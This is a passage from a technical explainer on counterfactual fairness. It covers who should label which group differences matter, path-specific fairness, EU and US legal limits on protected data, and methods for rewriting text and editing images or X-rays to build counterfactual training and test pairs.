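Some of the "correct" answers are also disputable. The questions in one set are about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation. The answer counted as correct is Black Americans if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and Black Americans' share of the job is below three-quarters of their share of the workforce. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those questions differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick the sets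 that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

### Who should decide

A language model could assign the labels cheaply, but recent evidence is a reason for caution. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a question called for different treatment and then answer it. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, so the models could recognize more differences than they had seemed to.

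The first step was often wrong, though. Half the questions in each set call for different treatment, but GPT-5.6 Luna put 96.7 percent of the affirmative-action questions in that class, so it must have mislabelled at least 934 of the 1,000 that called for equal treatment. It made the opposite error on the cultural-appropriation questions, choosing "different" for only 10.6 percent of them. Choosing "different" too often can also raise a model's DiffAware score without improving its judgement. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct labels hardly changed their final answers.

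Zhang and colleagues limited the models to a one-token answer, which left no room to reason. Demir and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and had it apply a written policy developed with domain experts. This should work better, but they still describe the resulting labels as contestable.

People should write the policy on which differences to ignore, even if a model applies it. Different people are qualified to settle different parts. A clinician can say whether sex changes a recommended test, and an employment lawyer can say whether an employer may consider religion. People from the groups concerned are more likely to recognize an insult that others miss. Whoever is accountable for the system should make the choices about values, such as whether to support affirmative action, and write down the reasons.

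At least two people should independently label a sample of pairs. If they disagree because the policy is vague, someone can rewrite it and have them label the sample again. If they disagree about values, "either" is a reasonable label for low-stakes requests. Demir and colleagues scored their "either" pairs by the standard for "same" and again by the standard for "different". Models trained for equal treatment did better than ordinarily trained models under both standards, so that comparison did not depend on which label was right. For loans or jobs, "either" is a poor compromise because it leaves whatever bias the model already has, so the accountable person has to choose "same" or "different".

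### Letting some effects of the attribute count

In hiring and admissions, a protected attribute such as sex often affects the outcome through something the decision-maker may legitimately consider. Suppose a warehouse job involves lifting 25-kilogram boxes all day, and the employer gives applicants a lifting test. Men will pass more often than women. Full counterfactual fairness would require the employer to cancel out the effect of sex on the test result, even though the job requires that strength.

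*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable such as the lifting test result a resolving variable, meaning that sex is allowed to influence the decision through it. It calls a variable that should not influence the decision, such as the applicant's height, a proxy. The test result should count as resolving only if the test matches what the job requires. If the test used 50-kilogram boxes but the job involved lighter ones, it would exclude many women who could do the job.

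Path-specific fairness applies the same idea to routes through a causal model. The developer marks each route from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, and the prediction must stay the same when the attribute changes along the unfair routes only. Take university admissions, where sex $A$ may affect the decision directly and also through the choice of department $D$. If the route through the department is fair, the requirement is

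$$P(\hat Y_{a'}(D_a)=y \mid x,a) = P(\hat Y_a=y \mid x,a)$$

where $\hat Y_{a'}(D_a)$ is the prediction for the same person with sex changed to $a'$ but with the department they would choose under their actual sex $a$. If every route is unfair, the department changes too, and the requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) shows how to do the calculation for one rejected woman. The numbers here are invented. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, let $Q$ be the applicant's qualifications, and let $D$ be the department's competitiveness. Suppose women choose departments that are one point more competitive on average, so $D = A + U$, where $U$ represents the applicant's other reasons for choosing a department. The admission score is $Q - D - 2A$, and applicants need a 6 to be admitted.

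A woman with $Q = 8$ and $D = 3$ scores $8 - 3 - 2 = 3$. If her choice of department is fair, we remove only the direct penalty of 2, which gives 5, and she is still rejected. If the route through the department is unfair as well, we also lower $D$ to 2, so she scores 6 and is admitted. Her admission therefore depends on whether we judge that route to be fair, which we cannot determine from the data.

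Kusner and colleagues accept an effect of gender on admission through choice of department if applicants control that choice. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) considers the case where social pressure keeps women out of certain departments, which would make the effect unfair. Similar disputes arise over qualifications. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a committee accepts the effect of race through college preparation but rejects its effect through test scores, because the scores may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. Another committee could reasonably object that college preparation also depends on access. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) treats marking variables as acceptable or unacceptable as a deliberate judgement that depends on the situation.

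Once someone has made that judgement, removing the unfair route need not reduce accuracy much. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) used the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, in which sex affected admission only through the choice of department. They added a direct bias in favour of men, then used their method to remove it. The method predicted with 67.1 percent accuracy, close to their target of 67.9 percent. But they had added the bias themselves, so they knew which route to remove.

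Someone making pairs uses the marked routes to decide what to change in the copy. They change the columns on unfair routes along with the attribute and keep any resolving variable at its original value.

### Which values to swap

Pairs provide evidence only about the groups they contain. Demir and colleagues used Black/white and female/male pairs, so their results don't show how a model treats Asian or non-binary users. Training on some groups may not help others much. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, training a model to treat some identity terms equally made its treatment of other terms only slightly more equal.

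Including non-binary people raises the number of gender comparisons from one to three (female/male, female/non-binary and male/non-binary), and each needs its own label under the three-way rule. It also reveals rules that use gender as a stand-in for something else. For example, a transgender woman usually has a prostate, and a non-binary person may or may not have one, so a rule about prostate tests should depend on whether the patient has a prostate.

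Attributes can also interact. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 percent of white men, 40 percent of white women, 40 percent of Black men and 60 percent of Black women, all with identical finances. The average is 50 percent for each race and for each sex, so a test that averages over the other attribute finds no bias. But changing only a person's race from white to Black raises the approval rate by 20 points for women and lowers it by 20 points for men. In one of their tests, Demir and colleagues average over gender when comparing races and over race when comparing genders, so an effect like this could cancel out.

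Testing every combination soon requires a large number of comparisons. Two races, three genders and three age bands make 18 profiles and 153 possible pairs for each item. Changing one attribute at a time, and repeating the swap at each combination of the others, takes only 45 pairs per item. The results for each combination are reported separately before they are averaged.

### Legal limits on using protected data

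Swapping words in a text or inventing applicants usually doesn't require data on anyone's real race or religion, but checking actual decisions for bias or making realistic copies of people's records often does.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, though they are still personal data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process the listed kinds of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. They must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.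 A provider who could find the same bias with invented pairs may therefore struggle to justify using real records.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The 2024 wording may no longer apply, so anyone relying on the permission should check the current consolidated Act.

US law has no equivalent general permission. Federal law generally prohibits discrimination based on protected attributes, with exceptions. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' questions, which reflect the law at the end of 2024, describes a synagogue that may consider only Jewish candidates for executive director. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Wang and colleagues argue that the decision does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that take group differences into account.

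Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding points to one group's scores after a model has ranked the applicants is close to what that provision bans. Training on counterfactual pairs is easier to defend, because the finished model applies one scoring rule to everyone, but an employer should still get legal advice before using data on applicants' protected characteristics to build the model.

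## Rewriting text about people

After deciding which pairs a model should treat alike, a developer still needs to create the copies. To make Laura a man in the sentence "Laura told her brother that the coach had praised her," an editor would write "Anthony told his brother that the coach had praised him." The name changes, the first "her" becomes "his" and the second becomes "him", and the brother stays a brother because he is a different person. Programs that automate this have had trouble with each of these steps.

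### Swapping words from a list

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), using a hand-made list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". A program copies the training text and replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner.

The word "her" corresponds to "his" in "her brother" and to "him" in "praised her", so a program that always replaces it with the same word will write either "praised his" or "him sister". Lu and colleagues chose between the two using part-of-speech tags, which mark the grammatical role of each word. This changes "Laura told her brother that the coach had praised her" to "Laura told his sister that the coach had praised him", which is still wrong because the list of word pairs has no counterpart for "Laura".

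The program keeps any gendered word that refers to the same person as a proper name, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". In "Laura told her brother that the coach had praised her", both uses of "her" refer to Laura, so the program only changes "brother" to "sister". The new sentence is grammatical, but it is no use for checking how a model treats Laura, whose gender is unchanged.

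Lu and colleagues tested the method on coreference models, which work out which words refer to the same person. Given "The doctor ran because he was late", a model scores the link between "doctor" and "he". To measure occupation bias, the team changed "he" to "she" and averaged the size of the change in score over many occupations. In one model, training on the rewritten copies cut this bias from 3.00 to 1.03, while F1 on the ordinary task went from 67.2 to 67.4.

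They also trained a small language model and measured whether "He is a" or "She is a" made each occupation more likely to come next. Naive swapping, which ignores grammar and names, cut the bias by 85 percent. The grammatical version cut it by only 46 percent, probably in part because it left many named people unchanged. These models are tiny by today's standards, and the figures are mostly of historical interest. But newer tools have shown the same trade-off, with stricter rules producing better sentences but removing less of the imbalance.

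### Pairing names

Leaving sentences about named people unchanged can even strengthen a stereotype, as Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name*. Suppose a text has five sentences in which "he" is a named executive and five in which "he" is an unnamed man who is tired. The program copies the first five unchanged and replaces "he" with "she" in its copies of the other five. In the originals and copies combined, "he" refers to an executive in 10 of the 15 sentences where it appears, up from 5 of 10, and "she" refers only to someone who is tired.

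They solved this by swapping names as well. They took the 2,500 most common names of each sex from US Social Security records, and an algorithm paired names that were similar both in frequency and in how exclusively one sex uses them. Matching on frequency alone might pair Taylor, which both sexes use, with John, so a man called Taylor would be renamed John and the sentence would still be about a man. Matching on exclusivity alone might pair the common name James with the rare name Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in sentences first written about men, and a model could learn to associate it with male contexts. Because "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, the program first has to check whether they are being used as names.

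If the list pairs Laura with Anthony, the example becomes "Anthony told his sister that the coach had praised him." This sentence is correct, but the brother has also become a sister. If a model responds differently to the two versions, an auditor can't tell which person's change of gender caused the difference.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replaced text instead of duplicating it. Duplicating every document makes nearly all word counts even and leaves the corpus with fewer distinct words than a natural text of the same length. Their program gives each document a 50% chance of having all its gendered words swapped and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The corpus stays the same size, but it contains only one version of each document, so it has no pairs for a pairing loss.

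In embeddings of single words, the most gender-biased words formed separate male and female clusters before treatment. Swapping names and replacing text reduced the purity of these clusters by 58 percent on news text and 39 percent on Wikipedia. But much of the bias remained. On Wikipedia, a classifier could still identify which gender a word had leaned towards with 88.9 percent accuracy.

The lists of word pairs can do harm. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a word for men. Strict pairs also leave out non-binary people and words like "breastfeed" that have no counterpart. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest extending name pairing to race but expect good pairs to be hard to find.

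### Languages in which other words must agree

In Spanish, "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means that the German engineer is very skilled. If the engineer is a woman, the sentence becomes "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Four words change, so using a word list to swap only the noun produces an ungrammatical sentence. Hebrew also marks gender on verbs, so those may have to change too.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that works in four steps. It analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must follow, and generates their new forms. For the third step it looks for the most probable set of tags $m$, where each $m_i$ records the gender and number of one word:

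$$P(m) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{(i,j)} \psi(m_i, m_j)$$

The factor $\psi$ is high when the tags of two grammatically linked words agree. The factor $\phi_i$ favours leaving a word unchanged, because it equals a constant $\alpha$, greater than 1, if the word keeps its original tag, and 1 if it doesn't. Zmigrod and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of about 2.7. Suppose $\psi$ is 20 when "ingeniera" goes with a feminine adjective and 1 when it goes with a masculine one. Changing "experto" to "experta" then scores 20 × 1 = 20, and keeping it scores 1 × 2.7 = 2.7, so the program changes it. If two linked words don't need to agree, $\psi$ is about the same either way, and the program leaves the word unchanged because $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

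Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The program produced the right form for 90 percent of words in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew. These figures overstate how well it makes changes, because most words in a sentence need no change. F1 for the changes alone was 82 percent in Spanish and 73 percent in Hebrew. In Spanish, the program missed about a quarter of the words that should have changed.

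Training on the copies still reduced gender stereotyping in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian language models by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. After training on naively swapped text, the Spanish model assigned the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno", which puts a feminine noun between a masculine article and adjective, about twice the probability of the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

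The program doesn't track which words refer to the same person, so in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine. It also doesn't distinguish between "alemán" meaning a German man and "alemán" meaning the German language.

The example sentence is harder to rewrite in Spanish: "Laura le contó a su hermano que el entrenador la había elogiado." The word for the coach now shows gender too, and "su" can mean "his" or "her". The program starts from common nouns, so it can change the gender of the brother or the coach. But it doesn't change names or identify "la" as referring to Laura, so making Laura a man would also require name pairs and a coreference model.

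### Models trained to rewrite

A model can instead learn to rewrite text from examples. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite short texts by changing one person's gender, race or age. The resulting dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs, 70 percent of which change gender. They trained a model on it, called the perturber, which takes a text, a word in it that refers to a person, and the new attribute. Given the example sentence, the word "Laura" and the target "man", it should write "Anthony told his brother that the coach had praised him", as the careful editor would.

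The team compared the perturber with two rule-based tools on a sentence about a woman who bends to "kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". One tool wrote "him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing. The perturber wrote "his friends cheek" and correctly kept the last "her", which refers to the friend. The perturber scored 86.7 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human's rewrite, and the tools scored 80.6 and 72.3. All three scores are high partly because most words in a rewrite stay the same. The perturber also had an advantage because its training data came from the same pool of workers who wrote the human rewrites used for scoring.

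PANDA covers race, which word lists often handle badly. The lists tend to omit "Black" and "white" because the words also name colours. The perturber still makes mistakes with race, such as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", where the article should be "An".

Qian and colleagues rewrote a 160-gigabyte training corpus with the perturber and trained a language model, FairBERTa, on the result. They counted how often swapping one description of a person for another significantly changed the probability the model assigned to a sentence. For gender, this happened with 35.7 percent of description pairs, compared with 40.6 percent for a model trained on the original corpus. For age, FairBERTa did worse than the other model, at 41.7 percent compared with 36.4 percent. Age is difficult to rewrite because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

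Collecting 98,583 human rewrites is expensive, and another language would need its own set. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained a rewriter on pairs made by correcting text rewritten with a word list. One model marks words that don't fit their context, such as "duchesses" in "The men are duchesses", and another replaces them. A classifier estimated that the rewriter changed the gender of 99 percent of a set of biographies, compared with 66 percent when trained on uncorrected pairs.

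*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automates the list of word pairs. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier learns from Wikipedia how the two words differ and finds other gendered words. A second model isolates the gender component of each word's representation and swaps it to find a partner. Most of the resulting pairs are sensible, but the list also pairs "Jesus" with "Mary". The remaining steps correct the swapped text and train the rewriter. Unlike the perturber, FairFlow is designed to change every gendered word in a text, so Laura's brother would become a sister again.

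In a test on biographies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.133 with the original training data, 0.055 with copies from a hand-made word list and 0.057 with FairFlow. Combining a hand-made list with the correction step gave the smallest gap, 0.044. The correction step therefore seems useful, while the automatic list saves labour but somewhat lowers quality. On online comments, FairFlow's copies were more fluent than the word list's, but 70.7 percent of them changed gender, compared with 79.0 percent for the word list.

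### Large language models as editors

A swapped sentence can be correct but have little context. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on such sentences makes a language model worse at ordinary language. In the paper's method, Context-CDA, a program first swaps the gendered words, and then a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrites the sentence with more context. The example might become "After training on Saturday, Anthony rang his sister to tell her that the coach had praised his passing."

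The method then discards the 30 percent of copies that the smaller model, the one due for training, finds most uncertain. To measure this, it samples several rephrasings of a copy, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the semantic entropy:

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_j)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of groups and $p(C_j)$ is the total probability of the rephrasings in group $j$. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 1, the entropy is 0. If they split into four equally likely meanings, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, and the copy is more likely to be discarded.

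Parihar and colleagues measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one, where 50 percent means no preference. For BERT, a small language model, the figure was 59.95 percent before training, 58.55 percent after plain CDA and 57.75 percent after Context-CDA. Context-CDA had a larger benefit for language ability. BERT chose meaningful completions over meaningless ones 79.9 percent of the time before training, 68.4 percent after plain CDA and 78.7 percent after Context-CDA. The results for GPT-2 were similar. So the added context mainly restores the language ability lost with plain CDA, and reduces bias only slightly further. This type of bias benchmark also has problems of its own.

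I would be wary of using Context-CDA to make pairs for testing. The added details appear in only one version, so they could explain a difference in a model's output. The filter also doesn't check for stereotypes. The smaller model may easily predict a stereotyped detail, and the filter will then tend to keep it.

A developer can also ask a large model to do the whole rewrite, but the wording of the request matters. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), instructions written as a single descriptive paragraph produced isolated prompts instead of pairs, so the team had to add numbered steps and a concrete example. The instructions in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also cover phrases that express two attributes at once. Changing the gender of "a gay man" should give "a gay woman", and changing his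 sexual orientation should give "a straight man". For the example sentence, the request should name Laura as the person to change and say that her brother stays the same.

Large language models can also check swaps. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), one reviewer judged the grammar, facts and context of copies made from a random sample of 100 sentences. Fewer than half the copies made by plain swapping were correct, and for gender only 40 percent were. When a large language model helped choose the words and judge the results, more than 70 percent were correct. But where this process made fewer substitutions, it reduced the imbalance in how often groups appeared by less than 10 percent. Because some copies were still faulty, developers should review them before using them for training.

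Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT's rewrites were good overall but sometimes left names unchanged, especially those of public figures, which could pair a man's name with a woman's pronouns. When asked to change Catholic to Muslim in "he converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism", Llama 3 wrote that he converted "from Islam to Islam". Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, but a reviewer should still look for them.

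### Common errors and how to find them

Changing the gender in a text can produce ungrammatical or impossible sentences. Word lists often miss reflexive pronouns, so a sentence about Laura "teaching herself" some Python became one about Anthony "teaching herself". A grammar checker will miss some of these errors because "Anthony was teaching herself" has a normal structure. A more reliable check is to search each copy for pronouns of the original gender and see whom each one refers to. Sentences about bodies also require a decision about whether to change body parts along with gender. Qian and colleagues left body parts unchanged to include transgender people. That may suit a general training set, but in medical text a clinician should review such copies.

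Programs that swap gendered words can make mistakes when a word has more than one meaning. In one biography, a program changed "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". A reviewer can find such errors faster by grouping the copies by changed word and reading a few examples for each than by reading copies at random, since each ambiguous word may be rare. For example, ten sentences containing "bachelor" will show whether the program replaces the word when it refers to a degree.

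Rewriting can change facts that should stay the same. Qian and colleagues' perturber turned Queen Victoria into a King Victor who never existed. Such errors may be harmless in data for judging a sentence's tone, but Qian and colleagues warn against using the method to train misinformation detectors. Smaller changes can do more damage because they are easier to miss. Tokpo and Calders' first rewriter turned a woman with a Bachelor of Nursing into a man with a Master of Nursing. If a hiring model then scored the man higher, the higher degree might be the only reason. To catch such changes, a program can extract the numbers, dates, qualifications and organisations from both versions and flag any that differ. A reviewer then decides which of the flagged changes the swap requires.

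Rewriting text with a word list can leave cues to the original gender. In one example, it changed a beauty queen's pronouns but left her title as "Miss Earth". It also gave her two new names, Joe and Gilbert, because the original spelled her name both Christina and Kristina. A classifier trained to predict gender can find copies that still read as the original gender. A reviewer should check these copies before deleting any, because the classifier may rely on stereotypes. It could flag a correct sentence about a male nurse as still female, and automatic deletion would then remove the copies that the training data most needs. Tokpo and Calders' first pipeline carries this risk because it discarded copies based on a classifier's predictions.

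Rewriting can add stereotypes and other cues that are rarely visible in a single pair of original and copy. "Anthony, a confident player" seems harmless on its own, but it is part of a stereotype if the men are usually confident and the women usually hardworking. To find such patterns, a developer can list the words that appear in each copy but not in its original, remove the intended swaps, and count the rest separately for each target group. Any word that is much more common for one group needs an explanation.

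Careless wording can cause the same problem even when it involves no stereotype. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing set of prompts about people of different races and genders. The prompts called 60-year-old military recruits "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on their race and gender. The clumsy form "a(n)" appeared in 27 percent of prompts about men, 33 percent about women and 47 percent about non-binary people. A model that responded to the wording could seem to be responding to gender.

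The safest remedy is to write the text once, with placeholders for the name, pronouns and other identity words, and fill them in for each group. A large model can still supply the context, as in Context-CDA, and every version will share it. This works well for new test prompts but is harder with existing text, because someone first has to find every identity word.

### Filtering and sampling

Automatic filters can reduce how much people have to read. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a grammar checker first removes badly formed sentences written by two language models. Another model then classifies how the meanings of two sentences relate. The sentences in a pair must have opposite meanings, such as that members of a group "chatter constantly" or "are quiet and reserved", so the filter keeps a pair only if this model gives a probability above 0.8 that each sentence contradicts the other.

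Counterfactual pairs need the reverse test, since everything except the identity should mean the same. A developer could replace the identity words in both versions with the same placeholder and keep the pair only if each version implies the other. This should catch the nursing degree but will not catch an error in the words that the placeholders hide, such as a wrong pronoun.

People should still read a random sample of the copies that pass. If 70 of 100 copies are correct, the true rate could plausibly be between 60 and 78 percent, which is too wide a range for choosing between two similar methods. Even if all 100 are correct, the error rate could still be about 3 percent, or 3,000 faulty copies in a training set of 100,000. The sample should include enough copies for each target group to estimate its error rate separately, because a model can learn to associate clumsy text with whichever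 group has more of it.

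## Altering images and recordings of people

Changing a person's apparent sex in a photograph takes more than replacing a word like "her", because people judge sex from many parts of a face at once. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin, brow ridge, cheekbones, lips and hairline. An editor has to change several of these together without altering the rest of the picture.

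This is difficult because other features, such as make-up and hair length, often correlate with sex but aren't part of it. The editing model that Jung and colleagues used tended to remove make-up when it made a woman's face more masculine. If a classifier then changes its prediction, the missing make-up could be the reason. Whoever creates the counterfactuals has to decide whether make-up should change with sex, just as they would have to decide whether "church" should change when "Christians" becomes "Jews".

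Speech recordings are even harder to alter than images. A face occupies one region of a picture, but the same sound wave carries the words and the speaker's identity, accent and mood all at once. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai et al., 2026) points out that attempts to remove one of these often damage the others.

### Moving a point in a generator's space

Early image-editing methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which makes pictures, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The generator makes each picture from a list of random numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space, and moving the point changes the picture.

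The obvious way to add an attribute to an image is to find the direction for it in a GAN's latent space and move along it. A GAN trained on biased photographs learns their correlations, so this can change other attributes too. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) gives the example of a collection in which people with hats often wear glasses. Moving towards "glasses" then adds a hat as well.

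To avoid this, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted two linear classifiers to the points, one for glasses and one for hats. Each has a direction of length 1, $w_g$ for glasses and $w_t$ for hats, and a positive score means that the picture contains the object. They moved each point $z$ to

$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^{T} z + b_g}{1-(w_g^{T} w_t)^2}\,\bigl(w_g - (w_g^{T} w_t)\,w_t\bigr)$$

where $b_g$ is a constant in the glasses score. The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed. The fraction sets the distance, so that the glasses score changes sign and the hat score stays the same.

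For example, in a two-dimensional space with $w_t = (1, 0)$ for hats, $w_g = (0.6, 0.8)$ for glasses and no constants, the point $(-1, -0.5)$ scores −1 for both objects, so the person has neither. Moving two units along $w_g$ gives $(0.2, 1.1)$, which scores 1 for glasses but also 0.2 for hats, so a hat appears. The formula instead gives $(-1, 2)$, which scores 1 for glasses and still −1 for hats.

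Ramaswamy and colleagues made 160,000 pairs using gender instead of glasses and added them to 162,770 real photographs of celebrities. They then trained classifiers for features such as smiling and wearing a hat. For the features with the most reliable labels, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points, and average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. Each gap has a margin of error of about five points, so the improvement is uncertain. In a separate comparison, the gap was 19.7 points with only the unmoved pictures added and 16.1 with the pairs. Adding only the unmoved pictures made the classifiers less fair than adding nothing, because synthetic pictures without their counterparts repeated the GAN's bias.

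The formula keeps only one feature fixed, so hair, background or apparent age may still change. This matters less when training a hat classifier than when finding out why a model treated two pictures differently. The labels can also be unreliable. In the celebrity photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues found men labelled "young" who looked older than women labelled "not young". Copying such a label to a version of the picture showing the other sex repeats the annotators' double standard.

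In *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) used a GAN that edits a given picture directly. Its training rewards edits that look real, in which a classifier detects the new attribute, and that can be edited back to recover the original. The last requirement helps preserve the picture's content, but it still allows changes that are easy to reverse, such as adding make-up to every man and removing it from every woman.

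### Describing the change in words

Most newer editors are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description. Changing one word of the description often changes the whole picture. "A photo of an Asian male doctor" and "a photo of a Hispanic female doctor" may produce pictures of doctors in different rooms.

*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) helps keep the pictures in each set alike by sharing attention maps among them while the model draws them. These maps record how strongly each word affects each part of a picture. More sharing makes the pictures more alike but can prevent a necessary change of shape, so the team generated 100 versions of each set with different amounts of sharing, then picked the best.

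The researchers generated 5.4 million pictures from 54,080 captions. The captions covered 260 occupations and pairs of attributes drawn from race, gender and physical characteristics. One filter used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to remove pictures that did not fit their captions or differed too much from the rest of their set. Another removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. A third removed sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes often enough. In a sample of sets varying race and gender, the third filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8 to 97.5 percent.

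Only 170,832 pictures remained after filtering, about 3 percent of the total. The CLIP filter may also reject pictures of people who don't look typical of their group, leaving a collection of stereotypical faces.

Howard and colleagues trained CLIP further on the race and gender sets and tested it on occupations left out of that training. They searched for each occupation without mentioning race or gender, then divided the most overrepresented group's share of the results by its fair share and took the logarithm. The average fell from 1.02 to 0.77, or from roughly 2.8 times a fair share to 2.2 times. It also fell on two collections of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 and from 0.323 to 0.283. But CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, dropped from 59.3 to 55.4 percent. They suggest mixing in real data, which might reduce that loss.

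An editor can also start from a real photograph. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a Google image model to turn each of 48 photographs of people at work into ten versions, covering five races and two genders. The researchers instructed the model to change mainly the facial skin and features, and to keep the pose, clothes, expression, approximate age, lighting and background. They allowed changes to hair only where the new face would otherwise look wrong, and forbade caricature.

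A drawback of keeping the clothes and body is that a woman's face may end up on a man's body. Chen and colleagues checked whether this mismatch produced their results. When models guessed salaries from the pictures, the gender gap was 0.112 on the study's scale for faces that matched the photographed body and 0.148 for faces that did not, so the mismatch enlarged a gap that existed without it.

### Chest X-rays and the variables behind them

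Researchers who edit one fact about a patient in a medical image must also decide which other facts should change with it. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared three answers in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, using CheXpert, a collection of about 187,000 chest X-rays. They trained models to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

Their image generator takes a patient's variables as well as the X-ray. They assumed that age affects the chance of effusion, and that both age and effusion reduce lung volume. Sex is a separate input with no link to the rest. Now suppose we remove the effusion from a patient's X-ray. The deterministic method changes the disease variable and keeps everything else, including the lung volume of a sick patient. The other two methods choose a new age $a'$ and lung volume $l'$ as follows:

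$$\text{undirected: } (a', l') \sim p(a, l \mid e') \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } a' = a,\quad l' = f(a, e', u)$$

Here $e'$ is the new disease status and $u$ is the patient's own background factors. The undirected method uses the age and lung volume that usually go with healthy lungs. Patients without effusion were younger on average (58.7 years against 63.1), so this method tends to make the patient younger as well as healthier. The causal method follows the arrows in one direction only, so removing the fluid lets the lungs expand but doesn't change the patient's age, just as we recomputed the taste for red cars while keeping the driver's aggressiveness fixed.

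The edits mostly worked as intended. Changing the disease shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method and 3.8 years with the causal one. Changing lung volume should not have changed the disease, but it did in about 31 percent of images even with the causal method.

To test the effect on training, Ibrahim and colleagues created a false link between sex and disease. At a bias level of 90 percent, 90 percent of the men in the training data were healthy and 90 percent of the women had effusion. They then added one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. For 1,000 men, the 900 healthy and 100 effusion images were joined by 100 healthy and 900 effusion images, making 1,000 of each. The synthetic images keep the patient's sex and change the disease and its label, whereas CDA normally changes the sex and keeps the disease and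 label, but both approaches weaken the link between sex and disease.

The detectors were tested on unbiased CheXpert data using the AUC, here the chance that a detector ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Across all settings, the AUC averaged 78.9 percent without synthetic images, 79.8 with deterministic copies, 81.5 with undirected copies and 81.7 with causal ones. The graph was most useful when few images had labels. At a bias level of 90 percent, causal copies made almost no difference when every image had a label (85.0 against 85.1), but raised the AUC from 78.7 to 82.1 when a tenth of the images did. At a bias level of 100 percent, where the generator's training images included no sick men or healthy women, causal copies raised the AUC only from 50.3 to 52.7, barely better than guessing.

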